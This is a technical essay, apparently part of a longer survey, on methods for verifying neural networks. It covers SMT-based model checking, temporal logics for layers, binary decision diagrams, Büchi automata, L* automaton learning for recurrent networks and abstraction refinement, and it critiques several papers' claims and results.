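Bounded model checking turns its question into a SAT or SMT problem, so the 2023 paper misdescribes the computation when it presents model checking as a way to move beyond SAT and LP. Naseer and colleagues themselves call the method "SAT-based model checking" in the workshop version, and the code repository is titled *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*.

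nuXmv contains several engines, so it matters which one did the work. For models with finitely many states, it offers decision diagrams and SAT solvers. For models with real numbers or unbounded integers, Cavada and colleagues replaced the SAT solver with an SMT solver called MathSAT5. The tool's official list of nuXmv's *Features* divides the algorithms for such models into SMT-based and abstraction-based ones, and the abstraction-based ones also send queries to an SMT solver. FANNet+ declares its noise without limits, so it needs an algorithm from this second group. The repository's instructions start nuXmv 1.1.1 through a script and do not name the algorithm, but any suitable one would rely on an SMT solver.

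In the 2019 paper on the original FANNet, Naseer and colleagues say they chose nuXmv, an "SMT-based symbolic model checker", because they expected tools based on decision diagrams to run out of memory. To support this choice, they call the diagram-based approach PSPACE-complete and the SAT-based one NP-complete, which would make the second easier. But these labels apply to different questions. For a system of true/false variables, deciding whether a bad state is reachable at all is PSPACE-complete, and deciding whether it is reachable within a modest number of steps that the user has fixed is NP-complete. A feed-forward network raises only the second question, with the number of steps fixed at one.

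The approach still has some merit. A nuXmv file describes the noise, normalisation, network and property in one language. An engineer who later wants to connect the network to an environment can add the environment to the same file, while a tool built only for input–output properties would need a new front end. FANNet also automates the loop that narrows the bound and collects counterexamples, but that loop could run on other tools, since the SMT solver Katz and colleagues published in 2017 already returned a counterexample when a property failed.

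The best argument for FANNet is its choice of questions. In 2019 most verification papers checked whether a network was robust within a given bound, and few examined how much noise it could tolerate, which class was affected first or which input mattered. The 2019 paper's claim to go "beyond network robustness" is therefore fair, but asking these questions doesn't show that its method goes "beyond SAT and LP".

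The claims to be first also became broader over time. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues claimed the first model-checking method for noise tolerance, training bias and input sensitivity. The 2023 workshop paper calls FANNet the first attempt to analyse a network with SAT-based model checking, and the extended version calls it the first with model checking of any kind.

The two later claims are too broad. Karsten Scheibler and colleagues had already applied bounded model checking to a neural controller in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015). Naseer and colleagues cite that study but classify it as SAT-based verification. By the same standard, FANNet would belong there too. If anything, the 2015 study is closer to the usual task of a model checker, because it unrolls the loop between a controller and the system it steers. The survey *Model checking deep neural networks*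 (2025) also lists bounded model checking of networks by Sena and colleagues in 2019. Neither Scheibler's study nor Sena's contradicts the narrower claim of 2019.

### How much machinery each property needs

The table lists the least demanding method that is enough for each kind of property. More general tools can also handle the simpler kinds.

| Kind of property | Example | Least machinery |
|---|---|---|
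| Input–output | noise up to 11% does not change the class | one satisfiability query |
| Largest safe bound | noise tolerance | a series of such queries, or one optimisation problem |
| Comparison of two runs | monotonicity, fairness | one query over two copies of the network |
| "For every … there is …" | every rejected applicant could be accepted after some permitted change | a procedure for nested quantifiers |
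| Counting | the share of noise vectors that flip the class | enumeration, or a counting method such as decision diagrams |
| Temporal, up to k steps | a controller keeps a pole upright for 50 steps | one query over k copies of the network and its environment |
| Temporal, without a limit | the controller keeps the pole upright forever | model checking, or another proof that covers runs of any length |
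| Probabilistic | a vehicle crashes with a probability below 1% | probabilistic model checking, or another way to compute or bound the probability |

Comparisons of two runs may look like a case for model checking, since "run" is its vocabulary, but a solver can handle them by duplicating the network. Monotonicity requires the output to move in one direction as an input rises. The one-input network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), should never rise as x rises. A violation is a solution of

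x ≤ x′ and f(x) < f(x′)

where x and x′ each pass through their own copy of the network. In each copy, either both ReLUs are active or both are inactive. If both copies are inactive, the two outputs are 0. If only the second copy is active, f(x) = 0 and f(x′) = −x′, which is lower. If both are active, the outputs are −x and −x′, and the second is again no higher. The remaining combination would need x > 0 and x′ ≤ 0, which contradicts x ≤ x′. The query has no solution, so f is monotone. The price of this method is size. A network with n ReLUs becomes a query with 2n, and the worst-case number of cases rises from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ.

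Individual fairness has the same structure. It requires that two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, receive the same output. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023) state this requirement for all pairs of inputs. For practical use, they select inputs, change the sensitive attribute, and require equal outputs for each pair. This takes less computation to check, but it guarantees fairness only for the selected pairs.

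Ordinary temporal logics such as LTL cannot express these comparisons. An LTL formula applies to one run at a time, but unfair treatment shows only in a pair of runs, each of which may be acceptable on its own. Model checkers therefore run two copies of the system side by side, as solvers do.

The 2025 survey nevertheless argues that model checking suits networks because it naturally tests safety and liveness, but its own overview gives little support for the claim about liveness. The properties it lists for the twelve approaches it covers are robustness, safety and consistency, where consistency means that similar inputs receive similar outputs. Only four of the twelve specify properties in a temporal logic, and two of those four logics were designed specifically for networks.

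### ReTL: layers as moments in time

Both of these special logics apply temporal operators to a feed-forward network by treating each layer as a moment in time. *Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines ReLU Temporal Logic (ReTL), in which ○ᵏx is the vector that the network produces from x after k layers, and x[i] is the i-th entry of x. Formulas compare such vectors and can combine the comparisons with X and U, where X moves one layer forward. They can also begin with "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃) over vectors of real numbers.

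For the two-input example, ○x is the hidden layer (h₁, h₂). If the noise can take any real value from 0 to 1, robustness becomes

∀x ∈ ℝ². (3 ≤ x[1] ≤ 4 ∧ 1 ≤ x[2] ≤ 2) → ○x[1] > ○x[2]

This formula is false, and x = (3, 2) is a counterexample. Here ○ applies a layer of the network and is not a temporal operator over a sequence, so the formula is an ordinary input–output property.

If a formula does use X or U, Liu and colleagues remove these operators before solving begins. They translate X φ at layer i into φ at layer i + 1, and φ U ψ into a list of alternatives, one for each layer at which ψ might first hold. In a network with two layers, F φ becomes "φ holds for the input, or after one layer, or after two". The procedure then splits every ReLU into its active and inactive cases, producing many linear systems. Liu and colleagues say that U is dispensable in networks without recurrent loops,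 but they keep it so that ReTL includes the syntax of LTL, and because they hope to extend the logic to recurrent networks.

ReTL is harder to check than a single query because its formulas can nest quantifiers. The example of the rejected applicants has the form "for every x there is a y", and no single satisfiability query expresses it directly. Liu and colleagues prove that checking is decidable for formulas with at most two blocks of quantifiers, as in this example. Their algorithm needs memory that can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, which places the problem in the complexity class EXPSPACE.

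The problem is much easier when the formula has only one block of quantifiers. The paper calls this case PSPACE-complete, but its argument shows only that polynomial memory is enough. For a formula that begins with "there exists", one can guess which ReLUs are active and which alternatives hold, then check a single linear system in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP, consistent with the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues. A formula that begins with "for all" can be checked by searching for a counterexample, which is a solution of the same kind of query. If the one-block case were PSPACE-complete, NP and PSPACE would be the same class, which almost no complexity theorist expects.

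Liu and colleagues tested a prototype on six randomly generated networks with two layers each. The first test asked whether a system of three linear equations has a solution. The formula does not mention the network at all, so it only checks that the program works, and the program gave the correct answer all six times. The second formula was

∃x ∈ ℝ². x[1] < 5 ∧ ○²x[1] = ○²x[2]

It checks for an input whose first feature is below 5 and on which the two classes tie. The paper calls such an input an adversarial example, although the term usually means a slightly altered input that receives the wrong class. Five of the networks had one. For one network, the first feature of the solution was about −2.5 billion, which is possible because the formula sets no lower limit. A third test checked whether the first output stays below 20 for all inputs between 0 and 1, and this held for four networks.

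Each of these checks took between 0.7 and 2.1 seconds and about 100 megabytes of memory. All three formulas have a single block of quantifiers and no X, U, F or G, so an SMT solver could have decided them directly. Liu and colleagues do not claim to compete with SMT-based tools. The tests show that the procedure runs, but they give little evidence of how it handles the harder formulas for which the logic was built.

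### BLTL: a logic for networks that do not exist yet

Tao and colleagues designed BLTL for binarised networks, which consist of blocks that each turn one string of bits into another. The term ▷ᵏx stands for the result of passing x through the next k blocks, and X moves to the next block. The logic can express robustness and fairness, and also statements about the interior of the network. The example in the paper is

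∀x ∈ 𝔹⁴. F (x ≥ a → x = a)

where 𝔹⁴ is the set of all strings of four bits. According to the explanation that follows it, some block turns every input of at least a into a. The printed formula does not express this. It contains no ▷, so it never applies a block to x and its truth does not depend on the network. Even with ▷ added, "for all x" in front of F would allow a different block for each input. The formula that fits the explanation is

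F (∀x ∈ 𝔹⁴. x ≥ a → ▷x = a)

Checking this property for a trained network with three blocks takes at most three queries, one for each block. Each query searches for an input of at least *a* that the block does not map to *a*, and the property holds if at least one query has no solution. The property is decidable because there are only finitely many blocks and bit strings.

Tao and colleagues use BLTL to construct networks, although the survey lists it among the methods for model checking them. They translate a formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence step by step and accepts or rejects it, and then look for an accepting path. Because the full automaton can become too large, their program builds only the parts it needs and uses an SMT solver to check whether the constraints along a path can all hold at once. Each constraint limits the difference between two integers,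 as in x − y ≤ c, and solvers handle conjunctions of these quickly. The solution determines the number of blocks in the network and some of their input–output relations. Ordinary training, one block at a time, determines the rest. In the experiments, the method improved robustness and especially fairness over the baseline while largely preserving accuracy.

Temporal operators are useful in this setting because the number of layers is unknown when the search begins. A formula with F or U can describe networks of any depth, while a formula that lists the layers one by one requires the depth in advance. A trained network has a fixed depth, so it doesn't need this flexibility. Temporal operators can still shorten statements about intermediate layers, but a solver can already express those statements because its encoding has a variable for every hidden unit.

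A number's position can also mean different things in different layers. In the pedestrian crossing, "cars have green" means the same in every state, so it makes sense to require that it eventually becomes false. But the fifth number in one layer of a network generally has nothing to do with the fifth number in the next, and the next layer may have fewer than five numbers. Liu and colleagues warn that a formula with U can compare vectors of different lengths.

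Steps have a more natural meaning in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries information forward. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers that case. Steps also have a natural meaning when a network acts on an environment and receives its next input from it, and the problem is then very different from a single solver query. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies ReLU networks in environments that can respond in more than one way. It proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system satisfies a reachability property. The problem becomes decidable if the property covers only a bounded number of steps, but the paper's upper bound, coNExpTime, still allows exponential time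 just to check a guessed violation.

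## Can a network be replaced by a decision diagram or a finite automaton?

The methods so far treat the network as arithmetic and use a solver to answer questions about it. Another option is to convert the network into a structure that model checkers traditionally use, such as a decision diagram or a finite automaton, and analyse that instead. The conversion can be exact for binarised and ReLU networks, but it takes a lot of computation. For recurrent networks, it is usually an approximation that an algorithm learns by querying the network.

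### A binarised neuron only counts

Tao and colleagues designed BLTL for binarised networks, in which the weights and the values passed between blocks are all +1 or −1. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) converts such networks into binary decision diagrams. This is possible because a binarised neuron's output depends only on how many of its inputs match their weights.

Take a neuron with n inputs. The product of a weight and its input is +1 if the two have the same sign and −1 if they differ. If m inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The neuron adds a bias b and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, so the condition is

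m ≥ (n − b)/2

The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least k inputs agree with their weights, where k is (n − b)/2 rounded up. In practice, binarised networks also normalise the sum before taking its sign. This usually just moves the threshold, but a negative scaling factor also reverses the comparison.

With three inputs, weights of +1 and no bias, k = 2. If 1 stands for +1 and 0 for −1, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. Its diagram starts at node A:

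| Node | Tests | Ones so far | If 1 | If 0 | Ways to reach "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 0 | go to B | go to C | 4 of 8 |
| B | x₂ | 1 | true | go to D | 3 of 4 |
| C | x₂ | 0 | go to D | false | 1 of 4 |
| D | x₃ | 1 | true | false | 1 of 2 |

The paths through B and C meet again at D, because it no longer matters which input supplied the single 1. This merging keeps the diagram small. In general it has k(n − k + 1) nodes, so the diagram for a neuron with 784 inputs and k = 392 has 154,056 nodes, while the neuron's truth table would have 2⁷⁸⁴ rows.

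The last column shows why counting is easy. From D, one of the two values of x₃ leads to "true". From B, x₂ = 1 leads to "true" for both values of x₃, and x₂ = 0 leads to D, which adds one more, for a total of three. A program can fill in this column from the bottom up in a single pass, and the time depends on the number of nodes, not on the number of inputs counted.

### Joining the layers

Suppose y₁ is the output of the neuron above and y₂ is the output of a second neuron, which outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. The network assigns class A if y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, and class B otherwise.

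BDD4BNN first builds a diagram that relates a layer's inputs to its outputs, and uses it to compute which outputs can occur. The pair y₁ = 0, y₂ = 1 cannot occur, because an input with three ones also has at least two, so the diagram for the next layer can leave it out. The program then joins the two diagrams and eliminates y₁ and y₂. The resulting diagram depends only on x₁, x₂ and x₃, and it assigns an input to class A if exactly two of its bits are 1.

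The input region is also a counting condition, because an input differs from a given one in at most r of its n positions when the two agree in at least n − r. The region around (1, 1, 0) with r = 1 contains four inputs, and the network assigns only (1, 1, 0) itself to class A. If A is the correct class for the whole region, the network misclassifies three quarters of it. A robustness query would return only one of the three misclassified inputs.

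BDD4BNN builds one decision diagram for each of a network's output classes, so it can count how many inputs the network assigns to each wrong class. It can also use these diagrams to find the pixel values shared by all images with a particular misclassification.

### What fits into a diagram

Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after converting the images to black and white and shrinking most of them. They allowed each construction eight hours on one processor core.

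Covering every possible input was feasible only for very small networks. A network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons required about three hours and 153 million nodes, and it classified only 27% of the test digits correctly. A network with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons exceeded the time limit.

Restricting the diagram to the neighbourhood of one image helped greatly. The largest network has 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 87%. Its diagrams took 17 seconds on average with up to four changed pixels, 403 seconds with up to five, and about three hours with up to six, a region of about 320 trillion images. At six changes, one of the ten images timed out. The width of the layers mattered more than the number of inputs. Two networks with only 100 inputs, but with 100 neurons in their first hidden layer, ran out of memory on all ten images at six changes.

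For a network with 180 hidden neurons, eight of the ten test images keep their class no matter which six or fewer pixels change. Flipping a single pixel can change the class of one of the other two, and the network misclassifies the last one even with no pixels changed.

An earlier tool, NPAQ, estimates the number of misclassified inputs with an approximate SAT-based counter. BDD4BNN finished all 120 comparisons, while NPAQ ran out of time on five, and BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster. NPAQ was set to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count in at least 80% of cases. Checked against the exact counts, 89 of its 115 estimates were that close. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NPAQ missed its guarantee, but 80% would be 92 cases, and a shortfall of three could easily be due to chance.

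The paper reports an average misclassified share of 97% for one of the 100-input networks at four changes. This average cannot be right, because the paper's results on safe distances put that share at 3% or less for four of the ten images.

Shih and colleagues had already built diagrams of binarised networks in 2019, using a learning algorithm that repeatedly proposed a diagram and used a SAT solver to find inputs on which the diagram and the network differed. Zhang and colleagues report that this took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons, with six changes to the input. BDD4BNN needed about 3 seconds for a network with twice as many hidden neurons.

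BDD4BNN takes only its data structure from symbolic model checking. It has no transition system, temporal formula or unrolling over time, although *Model checking deep neural networks* classifies it as bounded model checking. The main difference from SAT is that a diagram is slow to build but many queries on it are then fast, whereas a SAT encoding is quick to write but makes counting solutions hard. There is therefore little reason to build a diagram for a single robustness question about a single image.

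### ReLU networks as automata that read digits

A decision diagram tests a finite number of bits, but a real number can have infinitely many. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses Büchi automata, which read infinite words. A Büchi automaton accepts a word if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often.

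The paper writes a real number as a sign, some binary digits, a point, and an infinite sequence of further digits. The automaton reads several numbers in parallel, with their points aligned, so each symbol is a column containing one digit of every number. For a network with m inputs and n outputs, each column has m + n entries. The automaton accepts a word exactly when the output rows contain the network's outputs for the numbers in the input rows.

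The toy network from the first section, which computes f(x) = −x for positive x and 0 otherwise, has a simple automaton. If the input begins with a plus sign, the output must begin with a minus sign and repeat the same digits. If the input begins with a minus sign, all digits of the output must be 0. A few extra states handle numbers that can be written in two ways, such as 1.000… and 0.111….

The general construction starts from automata for single operations. Addition is the interesting case, because the automaton reads from the left while carries come from the right. Its state c records whether the next column has to send a carry to the left. If that column holds the digits a₁ and a₂ of the two summands and the digit b of the sum, the carry it needs from the right is

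c′ = b + 2c − a₁ − a₂

The automaton moves to state c′ if c′ is 0 or 1, and otherwise rejects. For 3 + 1 = 4, or 011 + 001 = 100 in binary, the columns are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The state starts at 0, then becomes 1, 1 and 0, and the zeros after the point keep it at 0. For the false sum 3 + 1 = 5, the third column is (1, 1, 1), which leaves the state at 1. The first column of zeros after the point then gives c′ = 2, so the automaton rejects.

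Multiplication by a fixed weight reduces to addition. Doubling a number means adding it to itself, and 5x is 4x + x. To multiply x by a fractional weight such as 3/4, giving y, the automaton checks that 3x = 4y. For a ReLU, it checks that the output equals the input if the input is positive and is 0 otherwise.

To build a neuron, the construction adds rows for the intermediate products and the sum, intersects the automata that check each operation, and then deletes the extra rows. It joins neurons into layers, and layers into a network, in much the same way. A last intersection adds the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. The property holds if the resulting automaton accepts no word at all, which a program can test in time proportional to the number of states by looking for a reachable loop through an accepting state. If the toy network's output must be at least −2 for inputs from −2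 to 3, the automaton accepts this word:

```
input    +  1  1  .  0  0  0 ...
output   -  1  1  .  0  0  0 ...
```

It encodes x = 3 and f(x) = −3, the counterexample from the first section.

The automaton for a whole network can be very large, because intersecting two automata can multiply their numbers of states. If each of the 300 ReLUs in a collision-avoidance network contributed only four states, the product could have 4³⁰⁰ states, about 10¹⁸⁰. Sälzer and colleagues prove an upper bound that is exponential in the size of the network and show that this growth is unavoidable unless P = NP. An SMT solver also needs exponential time in the worst case, but it can often discard most cases early, whereas the automaton has to represent the network's behaviour on all inputs before it is restricted to the region of interest.

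The paper reports no experiments and calls the approach "conceptual rather than practical", although the 2025 survey credits the paper with a prototype and tests on random binarised networks. One automaton describes everything the network does, which could be an advantage when comparing two networks, but Sälzer and colleagues leave open which tasks would make the approach worthwhile. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses Büchi automata to show that a specification language based on linear real arithmetic is decidable. The notes are about what is possible in theory, not fast algorithms.

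### Learning an automaton with L*

A recurrent network stores information in a vector of numbers, which it updates after each symbol. It is therefore a transition system whose state is the vector, but it has far too many states to list. Recurrent networks can also recognise sets of words that no finite automaton can. Bollig gives a proof that the emptiness problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every recurrent network whether it accepts any word at all.

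Some verifiers work on the network's arithmetic, as Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) do in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Others learn a finite automaton that approximates the network's behavior. Most of these use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

L* learns an unknown regular language, which is a set of words that some finite automaton recognises. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given word belongs to the language. An equivalence query presents a finished automaton, and the answer is either "correct" or a word on which the automaton is wrong.

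Suppose the language consists of all words over the letters a and b that contain aa. L* keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of words and whose columns are endings. Each cell records whether the beginning followed by the ending is in the language. If two beginnings have identical rows, L* treats them as the same state.

1. L* starts with the empty word as its only beginning and only ending, and also enters the one-letter extensions a and b. None of the three words is in the language, so all rows are identical. The first automaton has one state and rejects everything.
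2. The equivalence query returns a word that this automaton gets wrong, for example aa. L* adds aa and its prefix a to the beginnings.
3. The rows for the empty word and for a are still identical. But adding the letter a to each gives a, which is not in the language, and aa, which is. They cannot be the same state, so L* adds a as a second ending.

| Beginning | With nothing added | With a added |
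|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| aa | yes | yes |
| b (extension) | no | no |
| ab (extension) | no | no |
| aaa (extension) | yes | yes |
| aab (extension) | yes | yes |

4. The table now has three different rows, so the next automaton has three states. The extensions supply the transitions. The row for ab equals the row for the empty word, for instance, so the letter b leads from state a back to the start. The second equivalence query confirms that this automaton is correct.

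The run takes eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. If an extension has a row that none of the beginnings has, L* makes it a new state. As long as the language is regular and all answers are correct, L* ends with the smallest correct automaton, and the number of steps is polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

### Who answers the equivalence query?

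When the unknown language is that of a recurrent network, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the word. But no general method can answer the equivalence query exactly, which weakens the guarantee.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, divide the network's vectors into finitely many groups and compare a proposed automaton with this coarser version of the network. Where the two disagree, the method runs the network to decide whether to correct the automaton or refine the groups. Some networks led to automata with over 30,000 states, so the procedure stops at a time or size limit. Weiss and colleagues point out that even full agreement would not prove that the automaton matches the network.

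The common alternative is to test random words. Suppose the automaton and the network disagree on more than a share ε of all words, weighted by how likely the sampling is to pick them. The probability that N random words all miss the disagreement is then at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN)

To keep this below γ, N must be at least ln(1/γ)/ε, which is about 15,200 words when ε and γ are both 0.0005. L* may make many equivalence queries, and each could wrongly pass, so implementations divide γ among them and test roughly 1,400 more words for each query than for the one before.

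If all the words pass, the disagreement is below ε with confidence 1 − γ, measured over words drawn at random in the same way as the sample. The usual sampling picks every letter with equal probability and stops with a fixed probability after each one, so its words may look nothing like the sequences the network receives in use. The bound also does not cover an adversary, who does not choose words at random.

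*Model Learning* (2019), a survey, lists several more systematic tests, including random walks and the W-method, which derives a finite set of tests from the proposed automaton. Passing the W-method's tests proves equivalence only if the tested system has no more states than the automaton, as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains. Nobody knows whether a trained network meets this condition, since its hidden values allow an enormous number of states. Experiments therefore often use networks trained on small known languages. For example, Muškardin and colleagues (2022) used the Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages over a two-letter alphabet, according to *Model checking deep neural networks*.

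### Checking the property while learning

Checking one property may not require an accurate copy of the network. In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021) check the property on every automaton that L* proposes, however crude. The specification is an automaton, and the network satisfies it if the specification accepts every word that the network accepts. For instance, if the network is meant to recognise valid XML documents, the specification might require some closing tag after every opening tag.

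For each proposed automaton, a model checker searches for a word that the automaton accepts and the specification rejects. If it finds one, the program runs the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the automaton was wrong, and L* uses the word to improve it. If the model checker finds no such word, the program samples random words to look for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. L* uses any such word to improve the automaton too. If the sampling finds none, the program reports that the property holds, but only with the statistical guarantee described above.

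For the main experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with at most 30 states and five letters, and trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to imitate each one. They then wrote 138 specifications, all of which the original automata satisfy, so any violation is an error in what the network learned. Each check had a time limit of ten minutes.

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of network runs |
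|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learn an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, but checking while learning was over four times faster and produced counterexamples a tenth as long. Its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for the method that learns the automaton before checking it.

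The random tests used a cruder formula that requires about 16.6 million words before a test can report success. The average was 286,063 runs, so at most two of the 16 checks that found no counterexample can have reached that number. The others must have hit the time limit, so they gave no guarantee.

An automaton can also show that an error belongs to a pattern. For one counterexample, abcee, the letters abce formed a loop in the learned automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found such patterns, which they call "faulty flows", for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. Random testing alone does not indicate where to look for them.

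In another experiment, seven networks learned to recognise chains of contact between people in places such as a hospital and a school, and their accuracy on test data averaged 99%. But for every network, checking while learning found a counterexample of length 2, which is a single contact between two people whom the data never connect. This took 0.41 seconds on average, about as long as random testing, and the learned automata had only two states. The training paths contained between 5 and 15 people, so these errors lie outside the range of lengths used to train the networks and measure their accuracy.

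The method used to sample random words greatly affects how many violations are found and how quickly. In the longer journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the 138 checks with three sampling methods and a five-minute limit. Drawing words letter by letter found 94 violations in an average of 89 seconds. Drawing them using the proposed automaton found 109 in 38 seconds. A search guided by the network's own scores, which favoured words close to the border between acceptance and rejection, found 30 in 177 seconds. Changing the sampling method also changes the meaning of the guarantee, because ε then measures errors among a different population of words.

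*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* (Mayr and colleagues, 2021) applies L* directly to the set of violations, meaning the words that the network accepts and the property forbids, without learning the network's language or an approximation of it. The property can be any program that judges single words, so it need not be an automaton. If the learned language is not empty, the network certainly violates the property, because L* creates an accepting state only after finding a real violation. The automaton then gives an approximate description of all violations. If the learned language is empty, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound. The evidence in that case comes from the random words, and the automaton adds little because it rejects everything.

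### Beyond recurrent networks

None of this requires the network to be recurrent, as long as the learner needs only yes-or-no answers. An earlier method of learning tree automata, which can describe nested structures such as properly matched XML tags, had to search the internal state of a recurrent network to answer equivalence queries. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) replaces that search with random trees and the same kind of sampling bound as above. The method therefore applies to any network that accepts or rejects sequences, including transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

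The guarantee carries over with the same weakness, since it now applies to trees drawn uniformly at random. The size of the alphabet is also a problem, because the table in L* needs an extension for each pair of state and letter. With 26 states, five letters require 130 extensions, while the 50,000 or more tokens that a language model typically uses require at least 1.3 million. The network has to classify each extension combined with every ending in the table.

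## Do model checking's remedies for state explosion work on networks?

Converting a network into a diagram or an automaton does not remove the state explosion, because the new structure can grow just as fast. Engineers who check circuits and programs have developed several remedies for the same problem. Each relies on some feature of the system, such as details that do not affect the property being checked, narrow interfaces between parts, or many identical components. A remedy will work on trained networks only if they have the feature it relies on.

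### Abstract, check, refine

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Edmund Clarke and four colleagues introduced in 2000, relies on irrelevant detail. It works in a loop:

1. **Abstract.** Group the states and allow a step between two groups whenever any of their members have one. Every real run then has a counterpart in the smaller model.
2. **Check.** If a safety property holds in the smaller model, it holds in the original, and the loop ends.
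3. **Test.** Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the original system. If it works there, the violation is real.
4. **Refine.** If it does not, the counterexample is spurious. Split a group that made it possible and check again.

In the pedestrian crossing example, the property to check is "pedestrians do not get green in the first step". If the abstraction groups idle with waiting, the model checker reports a violation because the group has a step to walking. In the real system, that step starts from waiting, but the run begins in idle and has not yet reached waiting. Once the refinement separates the two states, the property holds.

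Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied this idea to networks in 2010. Leofante and colleagues, who include Pulina and Tacchella, describe their paper as the first on the automated verification of shallow networks. The network used the logistic activation function, a smooth curve that most solvers cannot handle exactly, so they replaced the curve with a row of rectangles. With rectangles of width 1, an input of 0.2 may produce any output between 0.5 and 0.731, although the true value is 0.55. Halving the width narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.622.

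The case study, recounted in decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), used a tiny network with three hidden units to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. HySAT, a model checker built around a constraint solver, proved that the predictions stay within safe bounds. A spurious counterexample led the program to use narrower rectangles but did not determine where to use them, so Pulina and Tacchella called the method "counterexample-triggered". They also added spurious counterexamples to the training data, which made the network safer. The blog post objects that a program could enforce such bounds simply by clipping the output.

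### Merging neurons so that the output can only grow

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, replace the network with a smaller, abstract one. They consider ReLU networks with one output and properties of the form "the output never exceeds c". They convert other properties to this form by adding a few neurons. The abstract network's output must be at least as large as the original's on every input, so if the abstract network's output never exceeds c, the original's doesn't either.

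Merging arbitrary neurons would break this guarantee. With its signs swapped, the toy network from the first section computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), which is 3 at x = 3. If a merged neuron takes the sum of the two outgoing weights, 1 − 1 = 0, the merged network always outputs 0. A verifier checking the merged network would then wrongly conclude that the original network's output never exceeds 1.

Elboher and colleagues therefore first split the neurons. They replace each neuron that has both positive and negative outgoing weights with two copies. Both copies keep the same incoming weights, but one keeps only the positive outgoing weights and the other only the negative ones. Working back from the output, the program then splits each copy again, so that raising a neuron's value either always raises the output ("inc") or always lowers it ("dec"). For example, a neuron with negative outgoing weights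 that feeds only "dec" neurons is itself "inc". The network still computes the same function, but with up to four times as many hidden neurons.

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and agree in both respects. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights for "inc" neurons and the smaller for "dec" neurons. This works only if the incoming values are non-negative, as they always are after a ReLU layer. Raw inputs that can be negative have to be shifted first.

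The following network adapts an example from the paper, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

y = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 5·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

The property is that y never exceeds 40. All three hidden neurons have positive outgoing weights and push the output up, so they can merge into one:

y = 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the merged network outputs 48, which violates the property. The original outputs 3 + 20 + 8 = 31 there, so the counterexample is spurious. To decide which neuron to split off, the program multiplies the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value at this input. The largest product is 3 · 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 · 2 = 4 for the third. Splitting off the first gives

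y = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 9·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

This network's output is at most 39, so the property also holds for the original network, and the verifier had to analyze only two hidden neurons instead of three.

### What merging gained

For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, splitting can raise the number of hidden neurons from 300 to 1,200. Merging them as far as possible then leaves at most four per layer, or 24 in total. But if every refinement fails, the loop ends with the full split network, which can be four times as large as the original.

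Elboher and colleagues compared plain Marabou with Marabou inside this loop, with a limit of 20 hours per query. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved.

| | Properties of the advice | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by plain Marabou | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, plain Marabou | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
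| Average size of the final network (original: 310 neurons) | 385 | 104 |

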